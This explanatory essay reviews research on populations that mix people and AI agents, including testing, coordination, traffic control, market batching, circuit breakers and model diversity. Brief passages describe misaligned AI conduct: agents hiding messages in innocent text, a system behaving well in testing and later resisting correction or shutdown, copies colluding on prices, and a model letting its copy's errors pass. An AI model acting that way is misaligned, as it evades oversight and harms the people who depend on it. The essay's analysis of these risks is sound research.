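The hypothesis is still speculative, as its proponents acknowledge by describing a future network. Single models are also steadily improving and may come to have the same abilities on their own. Once one model can do all the work on the financial report, dividing that work among several agents may still save money but is no longer necessary to get it done.

Tomašev and colleagues also make the hopeful claim that a population of agents may be easier to govern than one AGI. People can't easily read the thoughts of a single system, but they can regulate and record transactions between separate ones. The paper therefore proposes agent markets with built-in safeguards, along with monitoring, outside regulation and safety standards for each agent. Each agent must still be aligned, so the proposal supplements the usual safety work.

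The benefit depends on agents staying inside such a market, because having many agents makes governance easier only if somebody can see what passes between them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), on which the proposal builds, classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them and how freely their agents can deal with the outside world. It observes that an undesigned economy with no boundary would amount to agents taking part in the ordinary human economy. This is the default, and it is the mixed population that this research programme studies. Many transactions there are private, owners may be hard to identify, and agents may hide messages in innocent-looking text.

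### One threat or many?

Tsvetkova and colleagues urge policymakers to think of AI as many different machines rather than a single existential threat. They argue that even simple machines can cause serious harm when they are numerous and depend on one another, and that policy should encourage diversity.

Others think the main danger is a single misaligned, highly capable system. They argue that such a system could have goals that conflict with people's, behave well during testing, and later resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. If it were far more capable than everything around it, a varied population of weaker machines might offer little protection. Hammond and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom (2014) as representative of concern about existential catastrophe from AI.

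These positions can both be true, because a market crash and a dangerous superintelligence can each happen without the other. They can also describe the same event, because developers can run millions of copies of one trained model, and a fault in that model may then appear as the behaviour of a whole population. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant suspected that people would lose control through the unforeseen behaviour of millions of interacting agents. Another described multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a separate risk, and on that view it makes little sense to ask which of the two threats is bigger.

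The evidence that Tsvetkova and colleagues review gives policymakers reason to worry about interactions among many machines, as well as the threat from a single powerful one. It doesn't justify setting aside that second concern, because studies of auction programs and Wikipedia bots provide almost no evidence about how likely a highly capable system is to turn against people.

In practice, research on single misaligned systems competes with research on interacting agents for money, skilled evaluators and time with unreleased models. People worried about a single system can argue that alignment comes first, since no population that includes a misaligned system is safe. Others can reply that agents are already interacting, whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

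The two sides may also recommend opposite policies on diversity, which helps when a disaster requires many simultaneous failures but hurts when one failure is enough. Suppose that each developer of the most capable models has an independent 1% chance of building one that causes a catastrophe by itself. The total risk is about 3% with three developers and about 26% with 30. But if the feared harm is that most of society's agents fail at once because they share a fault, 30 different models are much safer than three. A government could address both risks by limiting who may train the most capable models while encouraging variety among the ordinary agents that handle payments or deliveries, although the line between the two groups would be hard to draw.

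### Would smarter agents avoid the problem?

Much of the evidence about mixed populations comes from simple bots, and an agent that can reason about the group might behave quite differently. Han and colleagues concede that the fixed-rule agents in existing models are far simpler than current ones, but they defend the models as a source of intuition about how a small share of machines can influence many people. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI makes these systems' dynamics harder to understand.

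The objection is right that 10% noise working for a colouring bot is no reason to expect it to be the best setting for a language-model agent. But agents that reason still depend on what other agents do, and reasoning can make that dependence stronger. Suppose 100 firms each let an agent manage their deposits at the same bank. A simple program that withdraws the money only if the bank publishes bad results would leave it in a healthy bank, but a reasoning agent may withdraw it because it expects the other agents to do so and doesn't want to be last. Language-model agents have also shown group effects of their own. For example, De Marzo and colleagues found that a group can settle on an opinion that its members lean against.

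Better reasoning probably helps with some failures more than others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents become better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals conflict with the outcome people want. An agent that is better at pursuing such goals may do more damage.

Cooperation between copies of one model shows how the same ability can be good or bad. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent may reason that its partner is so similar that it will probably make the same choice. Let p be the probability that it does. Cooperating is then worth 3p points on average, and defecting is worth

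p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating has the better expected result if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. If agents do reason this way, two copies that represent neighbours in a dispute could avoid a damaging fight. But two copies that set prices for rival shops could keep them high without exchanging a message, and a model checking its own copy's work might let mistakes pass.

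This strengthens the case for testing groups, but the tests also need to include situations in which cooperation would be harmful. An evaluator who only checks whether agents can work together would record the improvement in coordination as a good result.

### Has the framework predicted anything?

A more basic complaint is that researchers have mostly explained group failures after they happened. The flash crash and the fly book's price both make sense once somebody has worked out which rules interacted. The idea that machines help when they offset human weaknesses did lead to predictions, but some failed. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the risks they describe had not yet emerged.

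The argument about safety tests still holds despite this complaint, because it requires only examples where individual results did not carry over to a group. But deciding which populations are dangerous, and how much to spend on protecting them, requires predictions.

Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents might combine in dangerous ways. But they didn't specify under what conditions or how often this would happen, so almost any harmful action by a group would fit the warning.

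Suppose most of the agents in a large test joined an attack on an outside company. That would show that many agents can take part in the same harmful action, but it would be weaker evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe group. If most of them would also have attacked the company alone, the problem would lie in each agent, and a better individual test could have found it. And if all the attackers were machines, we would learn little about how people and agents influence each other in the same group.

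A useful prediction would state how much difference the group should make. Suppose agents working alone take a forbidden action in 2% of trials. If they don't influence one another, an average of one agent per group of 50 should take it under the same conditions. This holds even if the agents share a model, because correlation changes how the violations cluster but not the average. A researcher who expects influence could predict an average of at least ten, run the groups, and then replace half the agents with people to see whether the people restrain the remaining agents or join in.

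## How should an agent be designed for a population that already contains many AIs?

A developer who has two versions of an agent will usually test both and keep the one that scores higher. In a mixed population, the winner can depend on who the partners are. Take two invented bargaining agents. Agent A earns 8 points on average in a deal with a person and 2 in a deal with another AI. Agent B earns 6 with a person and 5 with an AI. If a share s of their partners are AIs, their average earnings are

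A: 8(1 − s) + 2s = 8 − 6s

B: 6(1 − s) + 5s = 6 − s.

A and B earn the same when AIs make up 40% of partners (s = 0.4). A earns more below that share, and B earns more above it. In a test with people alone, A earns 8 and B earns 6, so a designer who relied on that test would wrongly choose A for a market in which half the partners are AIs.

Adoption of A can push the share of AIs in a market past the 40% mark. If AIs are 20% of partners at launch, A earns 6.8 and B earns 5.8, so A is the right choice at that point. But if other firms notice A's results and use copies of it for their own bargaining until AIs are 60% of partners, A earns 4.4 and B would earn 5.4. The 4.4 figure assumes that A still earns 2 with an AI, as it did with the AIs on the market at launch. Once most AIs are copies of A, its earnings depend on how well it bargains with itself, which may not have been measured.

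Real agents also do better with some partners than with others. In the word-guessing experiment by Li and colleagues, Gemini agents scored much higher in chains with people than among themselves.

### Should developers train for people and machines separately?

Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend designing machines for each kind of interaction, with separate training for dealing with people and with other machines. They note that bargaining algorithms trained in human-only markets adapt poorly to negotiations between people and machines, and that driverless cars trained on human driving cause jams when they meet each other.

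The evidence behind the examples is weaker than the advice suggests. For the cars, the review cites a 2023 Mail Online story about 20 Cruise vehicles that caused gridlock in Austin, which the company blamed on pedestrian traffic, according to the headline. For bargaining, it cites *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 480 people that is mainly about how people react to an AI. Participants chose whether to bargain with a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an autonomous AI acting for a passive person. Most chose a person, and participants demanded more from the autonomous AI. Most of those who expected to earn more with the AI still avoided it.

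That result matters for testing because most tests assign partners and so don't measure how often people refuse to deal with an agent. If agent A earns 8 points from each person who bargains with it, but half the people it approaches refuse, it earns an average of 4 points per person approached.

An earlier experiment is more relevant to the problem of training on human-only data. In *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior* (Erlei, Awounang Nekdem and colleagues, 2020), one person proposed how to divide a dollar, and another stated the smallest share they would accept. If the offer was too low, both got nothing. The experimenters trained a decision aid on games that people had played without one, and it recommended an even split. If every proposer had followed the aid's recommendation, responders who did not know about the aid would have rejected 5.7% of offers, compared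 with 18.1% in a version where responders knew about it.

Part of that gap may come from differences between the two groups of 105 responders. When one group learned about the aid partway through, the rejection rate for the proposers' actual offers rose only from 22.9% to 27.6%, which could be chance. But about a third of that group thought the aid was unfair, and those people raised their demands by about 8 cents on average. Someone whose minimum rises from 45 to 53 cents will reject an even split. The aid had learned what people accept from each other, but finding out about the aid changed what some of them would accept.

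This supports training an agent with people who know that a machine is involved. The evidence is indirect for autonomous agents, because the aid only advised a person, and it doesn't cover negotiations between machines.

### What if the agent can't tell who its partner is?

Separate training helps only if an agent can identify which kind of partner it has. A combined agent, C, could bargain like A with partners it classifies as people and like B with partners it classifies as AIs. If its classifications are always correct, it earns 8 with people and 5 with AIs. In a market with 40% AIs, C therefore averages 6.8, while A and B each average 5.6.

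Now suppose C identifies partners of both kinds correctly with probability q. For any AI share up to 40%, C does better than A only if

q > (2 − 2s) / (2 + s).

When AIs make up 40% of the population, C only has to be right more than half the time. At 20%, it has to be right 73% of the time, and at 10%, 86%. When AIs are rare, most of C's mistakes are treating people as machines, so a developer with a mediocre detector would do better to release A.

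Labels help even if only some AIs carry them. If half the AIs in the 40% market disclose what they are, they make up 20% of all partners, and C can bargain with them as B would. Among the unlabelled partners, one in four is an AI, so C does better to treat them all as people. It then earns 6.2 on average, well above 5.6. But an operator might prefer to leave the label off, because people in the 2022 bargaining experiment avoided the AI or demanded more from it.

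Some interactions also involve people and machines at the same time. A car on a busy road has both around it, and a bid in an auction goes to all participants at once. An agent trained separately with people and with machines may never have encountered a person reacting to what two machines have just done to each other.

### Learning how a partner behaves

An agent may not need to know what its partner is if it can work out how the partner behaves. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on a plan first. A common approach works as follows:

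1. The developer builds a library of partner types, each with a rule that predicts what such a partner does.
2. When the agent meets somebody new, it gives each type a starting probability.
3. After each move, it raises the probability of the types that predicted the move and lowers the others.
4. It chooses the action that does best on average across the types, weighted by their current probabilities.

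Say the library contains a flexible negotiator, who gives ground in 90% of rounds, and a stubborn one, who does so in 20%. The agent starts at 50% for each. If the partner gives ground in the first round, the probability that they are flexible becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 82%.

If they do so again, it rises to 95%. The calculation is the same for a person and a covert machine, so it doesn't require telling them apart.

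The agent can still go badly wrong if its partner fits no type in the library. The probabilities it assigns to the types always add up to 100%, so it can become almost certain of a type that describes the partner badly. A negotiator who makes two concessions to build trust and then refuses to move would look flexible just as the concessions stopped. A sensible agent therefore checks whether any of its types predicts the partner's behaviour well, and acts cautiously if none does. Libraries also go out of date, much as the bots in the group formation game by Takko and colleagues kept pursuing the goal of an earlier game.

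Language-model agents can simply ask a partner what it intends. The answer is useful if the partner wants to cooperate and can do what it says. A rival has reasons to mislead, so the agent still needs to check what a partner says against what it does.

### Why practising with copies leads to private conventions

Ad hoc teamwork needs a few rounds of observation, but sometimes the first move determines the outcome. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately trained agents to coordinate the first time they meet.

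In a standard example, two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, each player gets 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

Many developers train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Here the copies soon settle on a convention of choosing one of the nine levers, say the fourth, and earn the full point every time. Another company's agent, trained the same way, may have settled on the seventh. If every training run picks one of the nine at random, two separately trained agents match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average.

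Other-play is a training method that prevents such conventions. During training, the program repeatedly shuffles the numbers of the nine equivalent levers for one of the players. One player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh, so choosing "the fourth" no longer helps, and any of the nine gives an average reward of 0.11. Both players learn to pull the tenth lever because its different reward makes it the only one they can always identify. Agents trained separately in this way then score 0.9 when paired.

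A developer who tested each agent only with copies of itself would make the same mistake as the company with the bargaining agents. The developer would choose the self-play agent, because it scores 1 in that test and the other-play agent scores 0.9.

Other-play requires the developer to know which options are interchangeable, which is easy with levers and much harder with words. Even with levers, people may not treat the options as interchangeable. If most people pull the first lever because it is first, an other-play agent that pulls the tenth will earn nothing with them. The developer may therefore miss a convention that people already follow because it looks arbitrary. Tsvetkova and colleagues similarly advise developers of self-driving cars and home assistants to allow for local driving culture and local attitudes.

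Another remedy is to train with many different partners, including clumsy ones. An agent that has practised only with experts may not know what to do when a partner hesitates or makes a mistake. The partners have to behave differently from one another, because highly correlated partners add little, as the formula for the effective number of independent agents suggests. For example, twenty copies of one language model may all fail in the same situations, even if each is given a different job description.

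Language models make the problem harder to notice. Agents that share a model may coordinate at once because they share habits. In the naming game, for example, nearly all the agents picked the letter A before they had interacted. A developer could mistake this coordination for a general ability to cooperate with strangers, but it can easily disappear when training differs. The two simulated drivers that blocked an ambulance were both versions of GPT-3.5, but they had been trained differently.

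### Tests with partners the agent has never met

To test whether an agent can deal with strangers, an evaluator must keep some other agents out of its training. Melting Pot, a suite of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, does this for agents trained by trial and error in simple simulated worlds. Developers can train their agents in a world as much as they like, and the evaluator then puts them into the same world with a background population they did not encounter in training. A background population is the set of other agents among which a new agent is tested or deployed.

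Some tests make the new agents the majority and mix in a few unfamiliar agents, while others make the new agents visitors in a population with its own habits. Suppose the locals in a fishing village take turns at the best spot. Greedy newcomers might do well as visitors, because the locals keep leaving fish for them, but badly as the majority, because nobody is left to take turns. Testing both ways would show that the newcomers' success depends on being rare.

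Melting Pot's standard score is the average reward of the agents under test. An agent can raise this score by exploiting the background agents, so the score is a poor guide to how they fare. The background agents are also programs, so a good score doesn't show that an agent gets on with people.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, applied a similar idea to language-model agents. Concordia is a software library for simulations in which agents describe in words what they want to do, and another language model, acting as game master, decides what happens. Entrants built agents for situations such as negotiation and collective action, and the organisers tested how well these agents achieved mutual gains with unfamiliar partners and in unfamiliar situations. A 2025 report on the contest found that the agents fell well short of the reliable cooperation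 the organisers were looking for, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Models have since improved a great deal, so the scores are out of date. The distinction between being agreeable and being able to uphold a norm is still useful, because an agent that always gives way may look cooperative in a short test but leave its group defenceless against free riders.

More recent work, all on machine-only groups, suggests that both an agent's partners and the network around it matter. Hemmatian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which groups of language-model agents did best with moderately sparse connections. In other studies from that year, coordination became harder as groups grew, and diversity in the agents' values improved performance until extreme differences made the group unstable.

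The same review reports that human groups solve problems best when the way their members learn offsets the way they are connected, a finding that could matter to designers. In a densely connected group, good ideas spread fast, and if everybody also copies the best solution so far, the group stops searching too soon. The same copying rule can be useful in a sparse group, where ideas spread slowly. A developer who sells one agent to many customers doesn't know which kind of group it will join, so a single setting for how readily it copies others will be wrong for some customers. The agent could adjust the setting based on how similar the answers around it have become, but somebody would need to test that in both kinds of group.

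### A car that smooths traffic for everyone

An agent should at least get along with its partners. Tsvetkova and colleagues also want designers to build in negative feedback, a response that counteracts a disturbance instead of amplifying it. The clearest demonstration comes from traffic.

On a crowded road, jams can form without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver slows a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and the disturbance grows into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards through the traffic. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested whether one car could remove such a wave. The researchers put 21 cars on a circular track 260 metres long and told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gaps. With people controlling the speed of every car, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. The researchers later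 let a program control one car's speed while a person kept steering.

The program, called FollowerStopper, tries to drive at a steady speed U, which an observer outside the track chooses. It deviates only if the gap to the car ahead becomes too small. Three distances determine what it does:

- Above the largest distance, the car drives at U.
- Between the largest and the middle distance, it drives at a speed between U and that of the car ahead.
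- Between the middle and the smallest distance, it slows from the speed of the car ahead towards zero.
- At or below the smallest distance, it stops.

If the car isn't catching up with the one ahead, the distances are 6, 5.25 and 4.5 metres. If it is catching up at w metres per second, each distance grows by w²/(2d), where d is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 respectively. At 3 metres per second, the distances become 15, 9.75 and 7.5 metres, so the car reacts much earlier. For example, suppose U is 7.5 metres per second, both cars are driving at 5.5, and the gap is 5.625 metres. That gap is halfway between 5.25 and 6, so the program sets the speed halfway between 5.5 and 7.5, which is 6.5.

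When the car ahead speeds up, an ordinary driver speeds up to close the gap and then has to brake. The controlled car lets the gap grow and uses the extra space when the car ahead slows down. The cars behind it therefore have less to react to.

Stern and colleagues ran two more versions. In one, a trained human driver tried to hold a steady speed given by an observer. In the other, which had 22 cars, a different program set the target speed from the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares the period when there was a wave and no control to the best period under control.

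| | FollowerStopper program | Trained driver | Program using its own average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variation in speed** | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| **Fuel used per distance, all cars** | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| **Hard braking** | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| **Cars passing per hour** | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

One car in 21 is under 5% of the traffic, so a small minority can change the behaviour of the whole. The trained driver's result shows that much of the benefit comes from how the car is driven and doesn't require a machine, although the machine followed the rule more exactly.

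The large figures for FollowerStopper come from its best 55 seconds, when U was 7.5 metres per second. At 8 metres per second, U was higher than the speed of the traffic, and a wave returned. When the observer lowered U to 7.5 again, the improvement was smaller than before: the cars used 32% less fuel than during the original wave, and 6% more cars passed per hour. The highest flow of the run came after the person had taken back control, so the gain in flow is much less certain than the smoother driving. The other drivers had also been told to close gaps, which stopped them from smoothing the wave themselves, and nobody could change lanes on the single-lane circle.

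*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) tested the ring-road finding on Interstate 24 near Nashville, as part of a trial with 100 automated vehicles. It reports that a single car driving differently in one of four lanes reduced both the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. A roadside system tracked every vehicle, so the experimenters could measure the effect on drivers who were not taking part. The result for one car supports the ring-road finding under much harder conditions, but it doesn't show what happens when half the traffic drives this way.

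A test on an empty road would not have shown any of this, because FollowerStopper is valuable for the fuel it saves other drivers, and without other cars around it is just cruise control.

### When considerate machines make things worse

Mathematicians have used congestion games to study what happens when more cars are considerate. These games treat traffic as a flow of many tiny travellers, each choosing a route. Selfish travellers minimise their own travel time, while altruistic ones also count the delay they cause to others. If everybody is altruistic, the total travel time is as low as it can be, whatever the road network. But *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) shows that a mixture of altruistic and selfish travellers can have a longer total travel time than selfish travellers alone.

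In an invented example, driving the main road takes one minute for each car on it, so the trip takes 30 minutes when 30 cars use it. Forty commuters can use the main road or a side road that always takes 30 minutes. Twenty machine-driven cars can use only the main road or a residential road. The residential road takes 30 minutes plus a quarter of a minute for each car on it, and 20 residents have no other route.

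If the machines are selfish, they share the main road with ten commuters, and the trip takes 30 minutes. The residential road, with only residents on it, takes 35. If the machines are considerate, each one adds the delay it causes others to its own travel time. On the main road, its trip takes 30 minutes and delays the 30 cars there by about a minute each, for a total of 60. On the residential road, its trip takes 35 minutes and delays 20 residents by a quarter of a minute each, for a total of 40. That total rises to only 50 when all the machines use the residential road, so they all move there. Commuters from the side road then fill the space on the main road until it takes 30 minutes again.

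| Minutes per car | Selfish machines | Considerate machines |
|---|---|---|
| 40 commuters | 30 | 30 |
| 20 machine-driven cars | 30 | 40 |
| 20 residents | 35 | 40 |
| **Total for all 80 cars** | **2,500** | **2,800** |

The machines gave up the main road, which helped nobody and delayed each resident by five minutes. The mistake was to treat the commuters' choices as fixed. A machine that had predicted their response would have stayed on the main road.

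The harm depends on which cars can use which roads. If the machines could use the side road, they would take it, and the total would stay at 2,500. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) gives conditions under which a larger share of altruistic cars is guaranteed to reduce total travel time. Every car must be able to use every route, and the network must consist only of roads joined end to end or side by side, with no cross-links.

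In *Designing for Emergent Security in Heterogeneous Human-Machine teams*, Brown (2019) found a similar dependence on access in a model of computer servers. An attacker slows one server down. People send each job to the fastest server available to them, while machine schedulers try to reduce the average delay for everyone. If everyone can use every server, adding machine schedulers never makes matters worse. With ten identical servers whose delay rises in proportion to their load, machine schedulers that control 10% of the jobs can make the best possible response to any attack.

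Brown then restricted access, so that people could use only two servers and the machines could use any except the one under attack. With ten servers, the machines now controlled 90% of the jobs, but the average delay was the same as if every job had been selfish. In the road example, the machines had made things worse. Both cases are theoretical, and real people don't always find the fastest route. Still, the cases show that machines designed to help everyone can fail to do so even when they control a large share of the traffic, and that a test has to reproduce the restrictions the agent will meet in use.

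### A test plan

A developer could turn these lessons into a pre-release test in which the agent joins groups of people and other AIs, and the evaluator varies four things.

| What varies | Possible settings | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of AIs** | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the group | A point where another agent becomes the better choice, or where people start to lose |
| **Mix of models** | Copies of the agent, one other model, several models kept out of training | Private conventions and shared faults |
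| **Disclosure** | All AIs labelled, half of them labelled, none labelled | People avoiding the agent, demanding more from it or distrusting each other |
| **Shocks** | None, an outage of the most common model, a false report that reaches every agent | Whether the group recovers, and how long it takes |

The evaluator should test shares of AIs well above the share at launch, because a successful agent will increase it. Combining all the settings gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 conditions, too many to run with people. The evaluator could first run most of them with simulated people, then use real groups for the conditions that look worst and for a few chosen at random, in case the simulation is misleading. In the conditions without labels, participants should at least know in advance that some members of their group may be AIs.

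The evaluator should report the agent's own score along with what people earn, how long they wait and whether they would come back. These outcomes for people should be reported separately for the agent's user, the people who deal with the agent and the people who only share the space, like the residents in the road example. The evaluator should keep some groups going after removing the agent, since steering assistance changed how drivers treated each other even after the experimenters had switched it off. For comparison, other groups should have either a person or the existing agent in the same position.

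Each group counts as one observation, so the test needs many groups. Suppose the developer wants to rule out a loss of more than 5% for people, and results typically vary by 10% between groups. For a harmless agent to have a 90% chance of passing in a given condition, with the usual 95% confidence interval, the evaluator needs about 85 groups with the agent and 85 without. With a looser limit of 10%, the evaluator would need about a quarter as many.

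The developer should write down which results would block release before seeing any of them. The ring road shows why. The program that relied on its own average speed saved 28% of the fuel and let 2.5% fewer cars through, so somebody who picked the measure afterwards could call it a success or a failure. A reasonable rule would block the agent if any of the following happened at a share of AIs it could plausibly reach:

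- The test cannot rule out a loss of more than 5% for the people who deal with the agent or share its surroundings.
- After a shock, groups with the agent fail to recover in the time that comparison groups need.
- The agent does well with its copies but causes serious failures with models it has not met.

The first condition is strict. Suppose the bargaining agents from the beginning of this section split 10 points in every deal, and people who bargain with each other get 5 points each. Agent A leaves a person 2 points and agent B leaves 4, so the rule would block both agents.

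## What can the operators and regulators of a shared environment do?

A developer who tests an agent thoroughly controls only that agent. In the earlier restaurant example, 50 assistants booked all 150 free tables in town and left the other 50 diners with none. No developer could have prevented this alone, because an assistant that booked only one table would have left more for the other assistants to book. A booking site that served the whole town could prevent it by collecting requests until noon and then giving each diner one table, which would leave 50 tables free.

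Operators and regulators of a shared environment can change how fast agents act, how similar they are, how they identify themselves and who monitors them. Much of the evidence on these measures comes from financial markets.

### Trading in batches

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive, so being slightly faster than everyone else is worth money. Suppose a dealer's program offers shares at $10.00, and public news suddenly makes them worth $10.05. The program tries to withdraw its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to buy. A rival's message arrives first nine times out of ten. Dealers make up for these losses by offering everyone worse prices.

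In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then carries out all possible trades at a single price. Arriving a thousandth of a second earlier no longer helps. The dealer has time to withdraw the offer, and if the offer stays, the nine rivals have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.05. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) points out that no new price can form between auctions, and that even the most urgent traders wait half the interval on average.

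The Taiwan Stock Exchange held such auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the shares of its 100 largest companies with shares in South Korea to account for the effects of the pandemic. After the switch, dealers lost more to traders who took their outdated offers, and trading became more expensive overall. The least traded shares in the sample had no net change in trading costs, and the effects on price accuracy were mixed.

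Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same switch, reporting that the quantity of shares on offer more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has an interest in the answer. But Aldridge also cites research by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which the switch improved trading in the shares of small and medium-sized companies, although individual investors in smaller companies lost more. The evidence for batching is therefore strongest for heavily traded shares, where traders compete hardest on speed, but it is disputed even there.

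European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading. Virtu's *EMEA Market Structure April 2026* (2026) puts them at 13% of share trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that month. ESMA's *Call for Evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, reports that continuous trading on public order books lost market share between 2022 and 2025, partly to such auctions. But an earlier ESMA review that Aldridge cites found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their price from elsewhere. Because the auctions depend on continuous markets, their growth doesn't show how well they would work as a replacement for them.

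### Would batches soften a crash?

Batching could also weaken the feedback behind the 2010 flash crash, in which fast traders' reselling sped up the mutual fund's program. Traders gain nothing by buying and reselling at the same price in the same auction, so much of the reselling would disappear.

Waiting also preserves orders that a market needs later. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, gives an example with four orders:

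- One seller wants at least 100 per share for 100 shares, and another wants at least 200 for 500 shares.
- One buyer will pay up to 100 for 100 shares, and another will pay up to 200 for 500 shares.

An auction trades 500 shares at a price of 200 and leaves the buyer who bid 100 still waiting. In continuous trading, the four orders can arrive in 24 different sequences, and 16 of these use up all four orders, including the bid at 100. If somebody then panics and sells a share at any price, it fetches 100 after the auction but may fetch only 1 after continuous trading.

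Jagannathan also took three months of real orders for one large Indian company's shares in 2006, a period that included two crashes, and recalculated the trades as if the exchange had used auctions. Auctions one second apart produced almost the same prices and the same crashes, while auctions one minute apart made the crashes considerably milder. The calculation assumes that traders would have placed the same orders, which he doubts for the one-minute version. But *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) argues from a theoretical model that auctions would do little for stability unless they were held about once an hour.

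An interval long enough to end a speed race may therefore be far too short to stop a crash. Slower trading also doesn't solve every problem. The two sellers in the earlier example learned to keep prices high even though each changed its price only once a day, and undercutting still lost money.

Exchanges also have little reason to adopt batching voluntarily. They earn money from trading volume, and Indriawan and colleagues found that volume rose when Taiwan abandoned its batch auctions.

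### Stopping trade altogether

A trading halt, or circuit breaker, is a cruder way to interrupt feedback. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. During the halt, programs have no new trades to react to, and people have time to find out what happened and decide whether to buy.

The five-second pause in the 2010 crash suggests that the second effect can matter more. The pause was too short to much change the previous minute's trading volume, which set the speed of the mutual fund's program. But traders could still place orders during the pause, and the price soon stabilised.

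Circuit breakers halted the whole US stock market four times in March 2020. According to *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, prices swung more and trading cost more just after the market reopened, but the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen furthest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts.

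The main objection is that halts can cause the panic they are meant to stop. When the index is down 6%, a fund that must sell today has a reason to sell before the 7% limit closes the market, and its sale brings the limit closer. This is called the magnet effect. China introduced circuit breakers in 2016 and suspended them after four days because many blamed them for panic selling, as BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* recounts. China's first limit was a 5% fall and its second, which closed the market for the day, was 7%, so after the first halt traders could tell that the second was close. The World Federation of Exchanges found no magnet effect in the US in 2020, where traders held back just before the halts. MIT Sloan describes a theoretical model in which merely having a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices.

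A narrower halt disrupts less unrelated activity. When the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched to continuous trading, it arranged to delay trading in a single company's shares if the next price would be more than 3.5% away from the average of the previous five minutes. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could similarly delay payments for one product after its price jumps suddenly. But a halt works only where the operator can stop everyone. In 2010 the futures market paused while trading in individual shares continued, and the worst share prices came after the pause.

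### Should regulators require different models?

A regulator who followed the advice of Tsvetkova and colleagues to encourage diversity among machines would first have to measure it.

Counting models isn't enough. Ten models offer little variety if one of them runs 91% of the agents, or if they all make the same mistakes. A better measure combines both facts. Let H be the chance that two randomly chosen agents run on the same model, which is the sum of the squares of the models' shares. If errors have a correlation of r₁ between agents on the same model and r₂ between agents on different models, the average correlation is

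r = H r₁ + (1 − H) r₂.

In a large population, the effective number of independent agents is then about 1/r. The table uses invented correlations of 0.6 within a model and 0.2 between models.

| Models in use | H | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1.7 |
| Ten models, one with 91% and nine with 1% each | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| Two models with 50% each | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ten models with 10% each | 0.1 | 4.2 |

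Even with unlimited models, the number could not exceed 5, because the models would still resemble each other. To find r₁ and r₂, a regulator would have to give many agents the same situations and compare their mistakes, because the two values can't be worked out from market shares alone.

One objection to enforced variety is that it makes some people use worse models. Suppose 1,000 agents run on the best model, and a fault makes them all fail on 1% of days. The second-best model fails on 2% of days, independently of the first. If a regulator moves half the agents to it, the average number of failures rises from 10 a day to 15, which is a worse outcome if every failure does the same damage.

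But damage may grow faster than the number of failures. A thousand stopped payments can cause a panic, for example, when a few would only be a nuisance. If damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, the split reduces average damage by 24%, but this benefit disappears if the second model fails on 3% of days. Whether to require diversity therefore depends on how much worse the alternative models are and how quickly simultaneous failures become dangerous. Hemmatian and colleagues also report that both human groups and groups of agents can be too diverse.

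A hospital or bank could use the best model for daily work and keep a tested fallback that runs on a different model. Developers could update a few agents at a time, so that a new fault would not reach all of them at once.

Existing rules deal more with dependence on suppliers than with similar behaviour among agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to assess whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier. Two banks that use different suppliers could both pass that assessment even if their agents would sell the same assets on the same day.

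### Who should know that an agent is a machine?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Act exempts some systems used against crime from this requirement, and has separate rules for labelling deepfakes and marking AI-generated content. Amendments passed in 2026 gave providers of existing content generators a few more months to add the marks, but did not postpone the duty to inform people. Since 2019, a narrower California law has prohibited using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

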